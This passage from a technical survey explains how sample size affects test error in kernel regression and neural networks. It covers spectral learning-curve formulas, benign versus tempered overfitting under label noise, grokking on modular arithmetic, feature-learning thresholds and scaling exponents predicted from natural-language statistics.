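To apply the formula to real data, researchers used to compute the spectrum numerically from a large kernel matrix. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid this for kernels that do not change when all inputs are rotated together, which include the kernels of fully connected networks.

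The method starts from the principal components of the images, which are the uncorrelated directions along which pixel values vary, and the variance γ of each. It approximates the kernel's eigenfunctions by Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials that are uncorrelated for Gaussian data. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of its components, each raised to the polynomial's degree in that component, times a constant that depends on the polynomial's total degree and on the kernel.

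Suppose two components have variances of 0.1 and 0.001. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the constants are the same for every degree, so the relative eigenvalues are:

| Function | Relative eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Linear in the first component | 0.1 |
| Quadratic in the first component | 0.01 |
| Linear in the second component | 0.001 |
| Product of the two components | 0.0001 |

The kernel learns a quadratic pattern in the strong component with fewer examples than a linear pattern in the weak one. The number of examples required to learn a pattern therefore depends on both its degree and the components it involves.

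Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and tested it on CIFAR-5m (a much larger synthetic version of CIFAR-10), ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They estimated the target's polynomial components from labelled images and could then predict the test error at each sample size, including the power law's constant factor. For artificial polynomial targets, they also predicted how many examples the kernel needs to reduce the squared error to 0.5.

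The approximation fails if the kernel is too narrow for the data. For the Laplace kernel and the tangent kernel of ReLU networks, the approximation also needs data that vary in many directions. It became less accurate from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to small tables of measurements, because the distribution of the simpler data was further from Gaussian.

### How closely trained networks follow the formula

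The test errors of networks trained near the kernel limit agree well with the formula. Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons on targets made from functions of a single degree on a 30-dimensional sphere. The test errors matched the predictions, and low-degree targets needed fewer examples. A three-layer network on a subset of 8,000 MNIST digits also followed the predicted curve.

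Simon and colleagues found that the formula agreed well with results from networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, it remained accurate down to a width of 20. They did not test it on larger data sets or on convolutional networks. They cite work by Wei and colleagues in which similar equations closely predicted the results of kernel regression on CIFAR-100, using the tangent kernels of residual networks, but that work did not test the equations on the trained networks themselves.

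The formula also helps explain when extra data has no effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2020 that networks stopped after the same number of steps have similar test errors at different sample sizes, unless the sample is small enough for the network to have fitted it already. Simon and colleagues treat training on n examples for a time t as similar to a ridge penalty of n/t, which keeps the threshold near 1/t. More examples lower the threshold only once training has run long enough to approach an exact fit. Their kernel experiments on MNIST followed the predicted curves, and a residual network on CIFAR-10 showed the same overall pattern.

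*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) extended the theory to the whole course of training. In its equations, more examples speed up learning in every direction. When the weight updates contain random noise, the test error can fall and then rise. The paper's theory relates the best stopping time to the spectrum and to the strength of the ridge penalty.

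Ordinary networks are often far from the kernel limit. This can reduce the number of examples they need, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count kernel regression among the settings that theory can solve, but list predicting scaling laws for deep learning in general as an open problem.

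Some evidence suggests that the order of learning carries over to networks whose features change during training. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks of this kind on polynomial targets, using Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m. The training time needed to reach a squared error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to 1/√e, where e was the eigenvalue predicted for the polynomial. The networks saw new examples at every step, so the experiment measured learning time, not how test error depends on the size of a fixed training set.

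## What exact fitting does when labels are noisy

Real data sets contain wrong labels, and a model with zero training error reproduces them. A larger sample provides more information about the true pattern, but it also contains more wrong labels to fit. It is therefore not obvious that, as the sample grows, the test error of an exact fit approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve.

In regression, the lowest achievable test error is the noise variance σ². In a two-class problem where each label is flipped with probability q (below one half), even a predictor that always gives the true class disagrees with a fraction q of new labels. Excess error is the test error above this minimum. Many experiments corrupt only the training labels and test on correct ones, so the minimum is close to zero.

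### Copying the nearest label

With enough examples, the stored input closest to a new one nearly always belongs to the same true class. One-nearest-neighbour prediction copies its label, which is wrong with probability q. The prediction and the new label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the test error tends to

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

This is 18% when q is 10% and 32% when q is 20%. More examples bring the stored input closer, but the method still relies on a single noisy label. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1967 result by Cover and Hart that the limit is at most twice the lowest possible error. In regression, the copied label has its own noise, and the squared error tends to 2σ².

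### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the limit of their test error as n grows:

| Outcome | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Lowest possible error | Lowest possible error |
| Tempered | Higher, but finite | Higher, but better than chance |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | Chance |

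One-nearest-neighbour prediction is tempered. Linear regression is catastrophic when the number of features grows with the sample size so that the model stays at the double-descent peak.

A weighted average of all the training labels can fit them exactly and still be benign. One such average in d dimensions gives each label the weight 1/s^d, where s is the distance from its training input to the point being predicted. At a training input, that input's own label has infinite weight, so the fit is exact. Elsewhere, more distant training inputs have smaller weights but are more numerous, so each doubling of the distance adds about the same total weight. The nearest label therefore has only about 1/log n of the total weight, and its noise matters less as n grows. The fitted function is smooth overall, with a narrow spike at each wrong label.

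### How weak directions absorb noise

Minimum-norm linear regression can produce the same kind of function, as Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. Their condition depends on the eigenvalues e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ … of the data covariance. After setting aside the m strongest directions, they define two effective ranks for the rest:

r_m = (e_{m+1} + e_{m+2} + …) / e_{m+1}

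R_m = (e_{m+1} + e_{m+2} + …)² / (e²_{m+1} + e²_{m+2} + …).

Both ranks count the remaining directions, giving less weight to the weaker ones. They equal N if N equally strong directions remain and are close to 1 if one direction dominates.

Let m be the smallest number for which r_m is at least a certain constant times n. The theorem states that, up to constant factors, the label noise adds

σ² (m/n + n/R_m)

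to the expected error. For the fit to be benign, both terms must tend to zero. The few strong directions must be far fewer than the examples, and the weak ones far more numerous. The sum of all the eigenvalues, divided by the largest, must also be small compared with n, or the model may fail to learn the true rule.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten strong directions with eigenvalue 1 and 100,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 0.0001, and the true rule uses only the strong directions. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, while the weak parts of two different inputs have a dot product of around 0.03. The weak part of each training input is therefore almost at right angles to the weak parts of the others.

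To fit a residual ε on one example, the model can add ε/10 times that example's weak part to the weights. This changes the output by ε on that example but by only about 0.003ε on a new input. The changes from 1,000 noisy examples have random signs, so their squares add, which raises the test error by about 0.01σ². This is the n/R_m term. The m/n term adds another 0.01σ², the usual error from estimating ten weights from 1,000 noisy examples. Fitting all the noise exactly therefore raises the test error by about 2% of σ².

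The weak directions also affect how well the model learns the strong ones. They add about 10 to each diagonal entry of the matrix of dot products between training inputs and almost nothing to the other entries. A ridge penalty of 10 would change the matrix in the same way. The strong features therefore get nearly the same weights as in ridge regression, about 99% of their true values, and the weak features fit the remaining residuals. If the weak eigenvalues were 0.1 instead, the implied penalty would be 10,000 and the model would learn only about 9% of the true weights. With 2,000 weak directions instead of 100,000, n/R_m would rise from 0.01 to 0.5.

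The solution has a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) bases its proofs on this split, although the training algorithm never makes it explicitly. The paper shows that the split also works for other norms, including the max norm that Adam favours in some settings, if there are enough weak directions. The ℓ1 norm is an exception. When each input feature is +1 or −1 at random, up to scale, the excess error of the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit can grow in proportion to log n. Earlier work had found benign overfitting with this norm, but only for Gaussian features.

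### Storing noise without using it

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five classifiers on a task with one informative feature, which takes eight values, and 16 irrelevant binary features. Random noise flips 15% of the labels on average. Each classifier trains on 4,096 examples and fits about 99.9% of them.

One of the five, memorise-and-smooth, is an extreme version of the split. It stores the training set in a look-up table and returns the stored label when an input exactly matches a training example. For any other input, it returns the most common label among the training examples with the same informative value.

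| Classifier | Excess error (percentage points) | Dependence on the sample (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 | 0.406 |
| One nearest neighbour | 12.5 | 0.642 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 | 0.660 |

The last column measures how much the prediction for a new input would vary from one training sample to another. It is 0 if every sample leads to the same prediction and 1 if both classes are equally likely. Nikolaou proves that all exact fits store the same amount of label noise, so the amount stored cannot explain the differences in test error. The fits differ in how much of that noise affects their predictions on new inputs. The look-up table covers under 1% of the 524,288 possible inputs, so its wrong labels rarely cause test errors. However, memorise-and-smooth has an unfair advantage because its designer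 specified which feature was informative. The random forest came close without that information.

### Which spectra are benign

When eigenvalues fall as i^(−a), the power law of the previous section, the directions after the mth have an effective rank r_m of about m/(a − 1). For r_m to be a multiple of n, m must be a fixed fraction of n. The ratio m/n therefore does not shrink as the sample grows, so a power-law spectrum is never benign.

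Mallinar and colleagues calculated the limit from the spectral formula, in which label noise contributes the amplification factor times σ² to the test error. For a power-law spectrum, that factor approaches a, so the test error tends to aσ² and the excess error to (a − 1)σ². When a = 2, exact fitting doubles the unavoidable error from noise, as one-nearest-neighbour regression does. In simulations with Gaussian features, the test error was already close to aσ² at 1,024 examples.

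This keeps the test error above a fixed level, however large n gets. In the earlier example with a = 2 and b = 1.4, adding noise with a variance of 10% of the target's power gives a test error of 46% of that power at n = 100, 30% at 1,000, 24% at 10,000 and 22% at 100,000. The error is approaching 20%, although the best predictor would reach 10%.

For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions, benign overfitting requires eigenvalues that fall almost as slowly as a finite sum allows, such as 1/(i log² i). Even then, the noise term shrinks only about as fast as 1/log n, so going from 1,000 examples to a million only halves it. Bartlett and colleagues consider this case unusual. They find that benign overfitting occurs much more readily in finite-dimensional data when the dimension grows faster than the sample size and many weak directions have similar strengths.

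At the other extreme, overfitting tends to be catastrophic when eigenvalues fall faster than any power law, as the Gaussian kernel's do in any fixed dimension. The Laplace kernel and the tangent kernel of fully connected ReLU networks have power-law spectra with a = 1 + 1/d for d-dimensional data, so the formula gives an excess error of σ²/d. This is 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 1% in a hundred. These kernels are less sensitive to noise in higher dimensions, but overfitting with them is not benign for any fixed d.

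A small change in the covariance matrix can turn benign overfitting into tempered overfitting. In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) construct two covariance matrices whose difference becomes negligible by the usual matrix norms as n grows. The excess error from noise vanishes with one matrix but tends to 0.17σ² with the other. The matrices differ by a tiny amount in each of many weak directions. Changing only a few directions matters much less, even if the change is enormous, because each direction can account for only a small share of the n units of learning. The results are for the same kind of approximate formula that Mallinar and colleagues used, and simulations agreed with the results.

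### Why smooth fits fail in a fixed dimension

The input dimension usually stays the same as more examples are collected. In one dimension, joining neighbouring points with straight lines fits the data exactly. At a fraction t of the way between two points with noise ε₁ and ε₂, the noise in the prediction is (1 − t)ε₁ + tε₂. Its variance is ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages two thirds of the label noise variance σ² over the gap. More points make the gaps shorter, but each gap still has a noisy label at both ends, so the excess error stays the same.

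In one dimension, the Laplace kernel tends to this straight-line fit, which has an excess error of 2σ²/3. The spectral formula, which assumes Gaussian features, gives σ² instead. That assumption is only roughly right here, but the formula correctly predicts that the overfitting is tempered.

Karhadkar and colleagues studied smooth functions that fit noisy labels exactly in d dimensions. They measured smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which combines the size of a function with the sizes of its derivatives up to some order. They proved that if an exact fit's norm is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible, its excess error stays above some positive constant, however large the sample.

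The proof starts from an exact fit made of separate bumps, one for each training point, which gives an upper bound on the smallest norm. It then selects a fixed share of the points that have noisy labels and are not too close to any others. The bound on the norm prevents the function from returning to the correct value too quickly around these points. Neighbouring points are about n^(−1/d) apart, so each wrong label makes the fit wrong over a region of volume about 1/n. There are on the order of n such regions, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows.

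With the usual squared version of the norm, the theorem covers orders of smoothness between d/2 and 3d/4. In ten dimensions, that means derivatives up to order six or seven. The theorem extends several results on kernels. According to *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025), Rakhlin and Zhai showed in 2019 that in odd dimensions, exact fits with the Laplace kernel do not approach the lowest possible error, and Buchholz later covered all fixed dimensions. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of kernels, adjusting the width does not solve the problem, even when the width depends on the training data.

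These theorems do not rule out benign overfitting by fits that are smooth almost everywhere but have very sharp spikes, because such fits have much larger norms. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) describes work by Haas and colleagues, who built "spiky-smooth" kernels that overfit benignly in a fixed dimension. They achieved the same with wide networks by changing the activation function. Low dimension therefore rules out benign overfitting only for fits that must be smooth everywhere.

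Karhadkar and colleagues cite a result by Kornowski and colleagues on standard two-layer ReLU networks trained on a constant target with some flipped labels. Overfitting is tempered when the input has one dimension, and benign when the input dimension is at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would meet the condition for benign overfitting with only about 30 training examples.

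### What trained networks do with wrong labels

Ordinary networks trained to an exact fit show tempered overfitting. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, divided the CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects and relabelled 30% of the training cats as objects, which made 3% of all training labels wrong. A wide residual network (Wide ResNet) trained to zero error on these labels classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects. It made few additional errors on other animals, although the only labels were "animal" and "object".

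Since 70% of the training cats had the label "animal", the best rule would have been to call every cat an animal. The network instead reproduced the proportions of the labels, as one-nearest-neighbour prediction does. Nakkiran and Bansal proved this behaviour for nearest neighbours and observed it in networks, kernel methods and decision trees.

Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets to an exact fit on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, varying the sample size n and the share of training labels they flipped. As n grew, the error on correctly labelled test images approached the share of flipped labels. With 20% of training labels flipped, the network misclassifies about 20% of clean test images. If the test labels were equally noisy, its error would be about 32%, the same as for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. The same pattern appeared with all ten CIFAR-10 classes and with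 photographs of house numbers. A small fully connected network failed to learn even a constant label from ten-dimensional inputs when a few training labels were wrong.

The kernel formula predicts less damage. With the dimension of 35 that Spigler and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, it gives an excess squared error of only 3% of the noise variance, which would rarely change a predicted class. Mallinar and colleagues suggest that classification may be more sensitive to noise than regression, but they have no theory for the slope of one. Nakkiran and Bansal found that kernel classifiers also reproduce label noise, so the discrepancy isn't just a difference between networks and kernels.

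Even an infinitely wide ReLU network in the kernel regime is tempered in a fixed dimension, so in theory width does not remove the harm from fitting noisy labels. *Deep lifts* (2026) considers networks drawn at random from those that nearly fit the data. If a share ε of the labels is corrupt, its upper bound on the test error levels off at ε times the network's width, up to logarithmic factors. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not show that wider networks do worse.

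### Early stopping and larger networks

Stopping training before the network fits noisy labels exactly can prevent much of the increase in test error. When Mallinar and colleagues stopped their networks at the best moment on two classes of house numbers, test error approached zero as n grew, even with many flipped labels. They also trained a fully connected network on a constant target with Gaussian noise. Its test error came close to the lowest possible value early in training, while its training error was still falling towards the noise level. As the network then fitted the noise, test error rose and settled at a higher value.

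Larger networks may need early stopping less. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the training labels wrong. All three first learned the correctly labelled images and then fitted the wrong labels. In the largest, which had seven layers, the test loss rose until about 7,000 passes through the data and then fell again, but in the two smaller networks it did not recover.

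Kubo and colleagues also compared the networks' average internal activity for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. The two averages grew further apart in the later layers. In the two larger networks, correctly classified test images produced activity much like that of the correctly labelled training images and unlike that of the mislabelled ones. This resembles the split into a simple part and a spiky part. They call the result benign overfitting, but they used only one sample size, so the result does not show that the excess error vanishes as n grows.

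In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled images and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. In smaller or shallower networks, test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as the networks fitted the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks did best after fitting every random label, so early stopping gave no visible benefit.

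The main experiment is a mild test, because the noise affects only cars and the test set contains no cars. Nakkiran and Bansal's results suggest that the errors would mostly be confined to cars. But Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found the same pattern when they put the random labels on cats and dogs instead, and when they used data augmentation and cross-entropy loss. This is hard to reconcile with the clear benefit of early stopping that Mallinar and colleagues found for Wide ResNets. The experiments differ in data, training and sample size, and none of them identifies the reason for the disagreement. Even if early stopping does not help, the final error may be well above the lowest possible error.

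Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a kernel model in which exact fitting can be the best choice. A fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The kernel has a linear part, which learns the rule, and a higher-order part, which mostly fits individual examples. As n and the dimension grow together, the higher-order part acts like the weak directions in the regression example, adding a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

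The outcome depends on the ratio of the kernel's linear part to its higher-order part. When 20% of the labels are random, the critical ratio is about 0.69. Above it, test error eventually rises during training and early stopping helps, though for one plotted kernel the gain is only a few tenths of a percentage point. Below it, test error falls until the fit is exact, but the kernel learns the rule less well than it could. At the critical ratio, the higher-order part supplies the best ridge penalty for this noise level, and the exact fit has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time. The kernel in this model is chosen in advance, whereas the networks in the experiments changed their features during training, and it is unknown how they would arrive at a similar balance.

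## How learning its own features changes what a network gains from more data

Unlike kernel regression, ordinary networks change their features as they train, and for some targets this greatly reduces the number of examples they need. This feature learning can also make test error fall in steps as the sample grows, because some features are impossible to learn below a certain sample size.

### Targets that depend on little of the input

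In one example, each input is 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if three particular bits contain an odd number of ones and −1 otherwise. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three bits, each giving a different rule. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all bits alike, so these rules all have the same eigenvalue. Since the learned fractions add up to n, the number of training examples, the kernel learns on average at most a fraction n/161,700 of the true rule. With 10,000 examples, at least 88% of the initial squared error remains.

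The examples contain far more information than the kernel extracts. A rule based on the wrong three bits agrees with each label half the time, so it has about a one in a billion chance of agreeing with all 30. An exhaustive search would almost certainly find the right bits from 30 examples. Gradient descent does not search exhaustively and may need many more examples, but it can change the features by strengthening the weights on the relevant bits.

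A target that depends on a single direction causes the same difficulty. Suppose the label is a cubic function of w·x, where x has 200 dimensions. There are about 1.35 million independent cubic functions of 200 variables, and a kernel that treats all directions alike needs on the order of that many examples, even though w has only 200 coordinates. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated how many examples are needed to locate such a direction. If the labels have a large noise variance σ², even the best possible method learns nothing about w until the number of examples n exceeds a constant times dσ², where d is the number of dimensions. Its estimate then jumps to a nonzero overlap with w.

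That threshold is set by how much information the data contain. For cubic functions, Nguyen and Barbier expect efficient algorithms to need more examples than this, because the problem is equivalent to one in which no known efficient method reaches the information limit. The number of examples a trained network needs therefore also depends on how well gradient descent can find the direction.

### Grokking on tables of arithmetic

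Modular addition allows a direct comparison of kernels and networks. Addition modulo 97 works like adding hours on a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with about 400,000 weights on some of the entries in this and similar tables, and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so the inputs contained no information about size or order.

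A network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out entries barely rose above chance before 100,000 steps and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

They also varied the sample size, using a table of products of permutations of five objects. Over a range of sizes, the final test accuracy was 100%, and only the time needed to reach it changed. Near 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time by 40–50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the table takes five to eight times as long to reach 100% test accuracy as one trained on 30%. The time needed to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. On some other tables, the network failed to generalise.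 For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it did not generalise within the allotted steps even when trained on 95% of the entries.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports clear thresholds for a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, which has a table of 12,769 entries. The transformer generalised immediately when trained on at least 60% of the table, and after a delay when trained on 30–50%. With 10% or 20%, it had still not generalised after 40,000 passes through the training data. The training loss quickly fell below 10⁻⁶ in every case.

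Later measurements also show a longer delay with less data, but they differ on the minimum amount needed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found grokking at 33%, 31% and 30% of the table, with the delay growing as the share fell. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) chose 20% of the table modulo 97 to produce grokking, because in its set-up larger shares led to generalisation without the delay. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues describe a network that reached full test accuracy with only 12% of the table modulo 113, after about 18 million passes. That result shows that *When Data Falls Short* (2025) goes too far in describing generalisation below 25% as impossible. It started from 35% and found no grokking at 25% or 10%, but it stopped training after at most 30,000 passes. Many of the reported thresholds therefore depend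 on how long the experimenters trained their networks.

### Why more data favours the general rule

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by the relative efficiency of two kinds of circuit, meaning parts of the network that compute an answer. A memorising circuit stores the training entries, while a generalising circuit computes the rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs for the correct answers with small weights. Cross-entropy rewards large outputs for the correct answers and weight decay penalises large weights, so training with both favours the more efficient circuit.

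A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has more to store. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for each added example, so its weights don't need to grow. Suppose the generalising circuit needs weights with a squared length of 1,000, and the memorising circuit needs a squared length of 1 per example. The memorising circuit then needs smaller weights than the generalising circuit with 500 examples and larger weights with 2,000. The two need weights of equal size at 1,000 examples, which is the critical sample size.

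For modular addition, researchers have worked out the generalising circuit. It represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number. The network combines the angles for a and b using trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c an output of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

added up over several values of k. This is largest when c is the correct answer. One value of k may be too little. When p is 113 and k is 1, an answer that is off by one still gets 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. When k is 40, it gets −0.61. The same few angles work for the whole table, however many entries are in the training set.

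The delay occurs because the circuit takes longer to learn than memorisation does. The network first memorises, and then weight decay gradually shifts it to the circuit, which can produce outputs of the same size with smaller weights. To measure the weights each solution needs, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which allow only memorisation, and others on large samples, where they confirmed that the trigonometric circuit produced nearly all of the output. For outputs of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as n grew, while the generalising ones did not. The size of the weights needed varied considerably between random initialisations.

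The explanation also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they were perfect, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. The critical size was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted, because weight decay affects both circuits. These networks had already found the rule and training moved them away from it, which is strong evidence that sample size affects more than how hard the rule is to find.

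Near the critical size, the two circuits can coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on samples of 1,500 to 2,050 entries. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, and many others stayed at that level for millions of passes before improving. One of the 200 reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 entries, whereas networks that started from the general rule ended at that level with 800 to 1,000. The critical size therefore depends on where training starts, and Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified.

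The main weakness of the explanation is its reliance on weight decay. Power and colleagues trained a network on division without weight decay, and it still generalised. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar but slower effect, which is plausible because efficiency is closely related to the normalised margin. They also point out that modular addition is unusual because it has no circuits with efficiency between that of the two kinds. Tasks such as language modelling involve many circuits, so a single sharp threshold is less likely.

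Sample size can also have a threshold effect without a long delay between memorisation and generalisation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats grokking as a race between the two. In 89 of its runs on modular division, networks reached 99% accuracy on held-out entries before they reached it on the training entries, so generalisation was not delayed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured a threshold in the share of data used for training in networks with about 12,000 weights, although they memorised only slightly before they generalised.

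### How many table entries a kernel needs

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) compared how many samples kernels and networks need to learn addition modulo p. They proved that a kernel unaffected by renaming the numbers can achieve a low test error only if it trains on at least a fixed share of the p² entries in the addition table, however large p is. The initial kernel of a standard network has this symmetry on average. With fewer entries, such a kernel can still fit its training data exactly.

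A two-layer network that changes its features can generalise from a share of the table that shrinks as p grows. About p^(5/3) entries are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms, if the network classifies the training entries with a large enough margin relative to its largest weight. That is 21% of the table for p = 113 and 10% for p = 1,009. The advantage over a kernel is modest at the sizes used in most experiments, but it grows without limit as p increases. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that suitable networks exist, and found them in experiments using gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight. The penalty imitates AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

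Their experiments also connect the sample sizes to the delay. The network's tangent kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training entries, then changed drastically. The network therefore behaved like a kernel method while it memorised the entries, then learned new features. Smaller starting weights, which make feature learning start sooner, shortened the delay and could remove it.

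However, a delay alone is not evidence of feature learning. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are closely related to kernel regression. The gap in sample size is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how long either method trains.

### When features become learnable one by one

Targets with many features can have many thresholds. Nguyen and Barbier studied labels generated by a network with one hidden layer,

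y = v₁φ(w₁·x) + … + v_k φ(w_k·x) + noise,

where φ is the activation function and each direction wᵢ is a feature of strength vᵢ. They derived the lowest test error that any method could achieve from n examples. Feature i is learnable only if

(n/d) vᵢ² / (σ² + E)

exceeds a constant set by the activation function, where E is the current test error. As in kernel regression, the unlearned part of the target acts as extra noise. As n grows, the features pass the threshold in order of strength, and the test error drops each time.

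Suppose vᵢ² falls as i^(−c), with c above 1. Feature i then becomes learnable at a sample size roughly proportional to i^c. For c = 2 and a very large number of features, if N examples are enough for the first feature and the noise stays about the same, the steps are as follows:

| Examples | Features learned | Share of the target still unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 39% |
| 4N | 2 | 24% |
| 100N | 10 | 6% |
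| 10,000N | 100 | 0.6% |

The later steps are smaller and, on a logarithmic scale, closer together, so they merge into a smooth curve. The number of learned features grows as (n/d)^(1/c), and the error from unlearned features falls as n^(−(1 − 1/c)). Each learned feature adds an estimation error of about d/n, and the sum of these errors falls at the same rate. With c = 2, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of learned features and halves the test error. Once the network has learned all k features, only the estimation error remains, and it falls as 1/n.

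The derivation is heuristic and assumes unlimited computing time, and the sudden jumps require certain activation functions, including odd functions such as tanh. Networks trained with Adam nevertheless followed both power laws closely when their width was near the number of learnable features. Wider networks did worse because they fitted noise along directions they could not yet learn. Even with the largest samples, about 5% of the weakest features remained unlearned. One of the main comparisons used twice as many examples as the full-width network had first-layer weights, so these experiments are not primarily about exact fits.

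*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) also covers exact fits. It analyses a two-layer network with squared activations, trained on a finite, noisy sample. If the squared strengths of the target's directions again fall as i^(−c), and the best width is used for each sample size, the test error falls with the same exponent, 1 − 1/c. Limiting the width makes the network concentrate on the strongest directions, much as an explicit penalty would.

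With weak regularisation, more data can still increase test error. For a range of widths, a network with h hidden neurons and d inputs has a test error proportional to n/(hd) while it has more weights than training examples (n). The error peaks near the interpolation threshold at n = hd and then falls as hd/n, so learning features does not remove the double-descent peak. In very wide networks, test error first falls at the best possible rate but later rises as n^(2/5), until n is of the order of d². These results come from a non-rigorous method, but they closely match networks trained with 400 inputs.

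A similar staircase can appear over training time. In Ziyin, Xu and colleagues' *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), features switch on one after another during training, and when there are many features, the staircase's steps merge into a power law. This result is about the number of training steps, and the paper does not cover the effect of sample size.

### Predicting the exponent for text

For language models, the strengths of the features are unknown, but statistics of the text may be enough to predict the exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It examines how the test loss, the average cross-entropy on new text, depends on n, which here is the number of training tokens.

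Their theory needs two measurements. The first is the conditional entropy H_m, the lowest average loss possible for a predictor that sees only the previous m tokens. Longer contexts help, but by less and less, and the theory assumes that

H_m − H_∞ ∝ m^(−g),

where H_∞ is the limit for very long contexts. The second measurement is the correlation between tokens m positions apart. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often the pair occurs at that distance with how often it would occur by chance. These differences form a matrix, whose largest singular value measures the strongest correlation. It falls roughly as m^(−b).

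A sample of n tokens gives only an estimate of this matrix, with random errors of about 1/√n. The correlation at distance m is detectable when m^(−b) is larger than these errors, so the greatest usable distance, or horizon, grows as

m* ∝ n^(1/(2b)).

If a model makes good use of everything within its horizon, its test loss is close to the conditional entropy at that distance. Putting m* into the formula for the entropy gives

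test loss − H_∞ ∝ n^(−g/(2b)).

More tokens thus lower the loss mainly by revealing correlations over longer distances. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (TinyStories) and on Wikipedia articles (WikiText).

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent b | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
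| Predicted loss exponent g/(2b) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth of the horizon with ten times the tokens | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Tokens needed to halve the loss above H_∞ | 42 times as many | 136 times as many |

Counting token pairs gives b directly, but counting cannot give g because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. To estimate g, Cagnetta and colleagues trained language models on large samples and measured their loss at each context length. This loss cannot be lower than H_m, and at short lengths it had almost stopped falling as they added data. Several architectures gave consistent values of g. The prediction has no parameter fitted to the learning curve, but it depends on trained models. For WikiText, the central value of g is based on only three context lengths.

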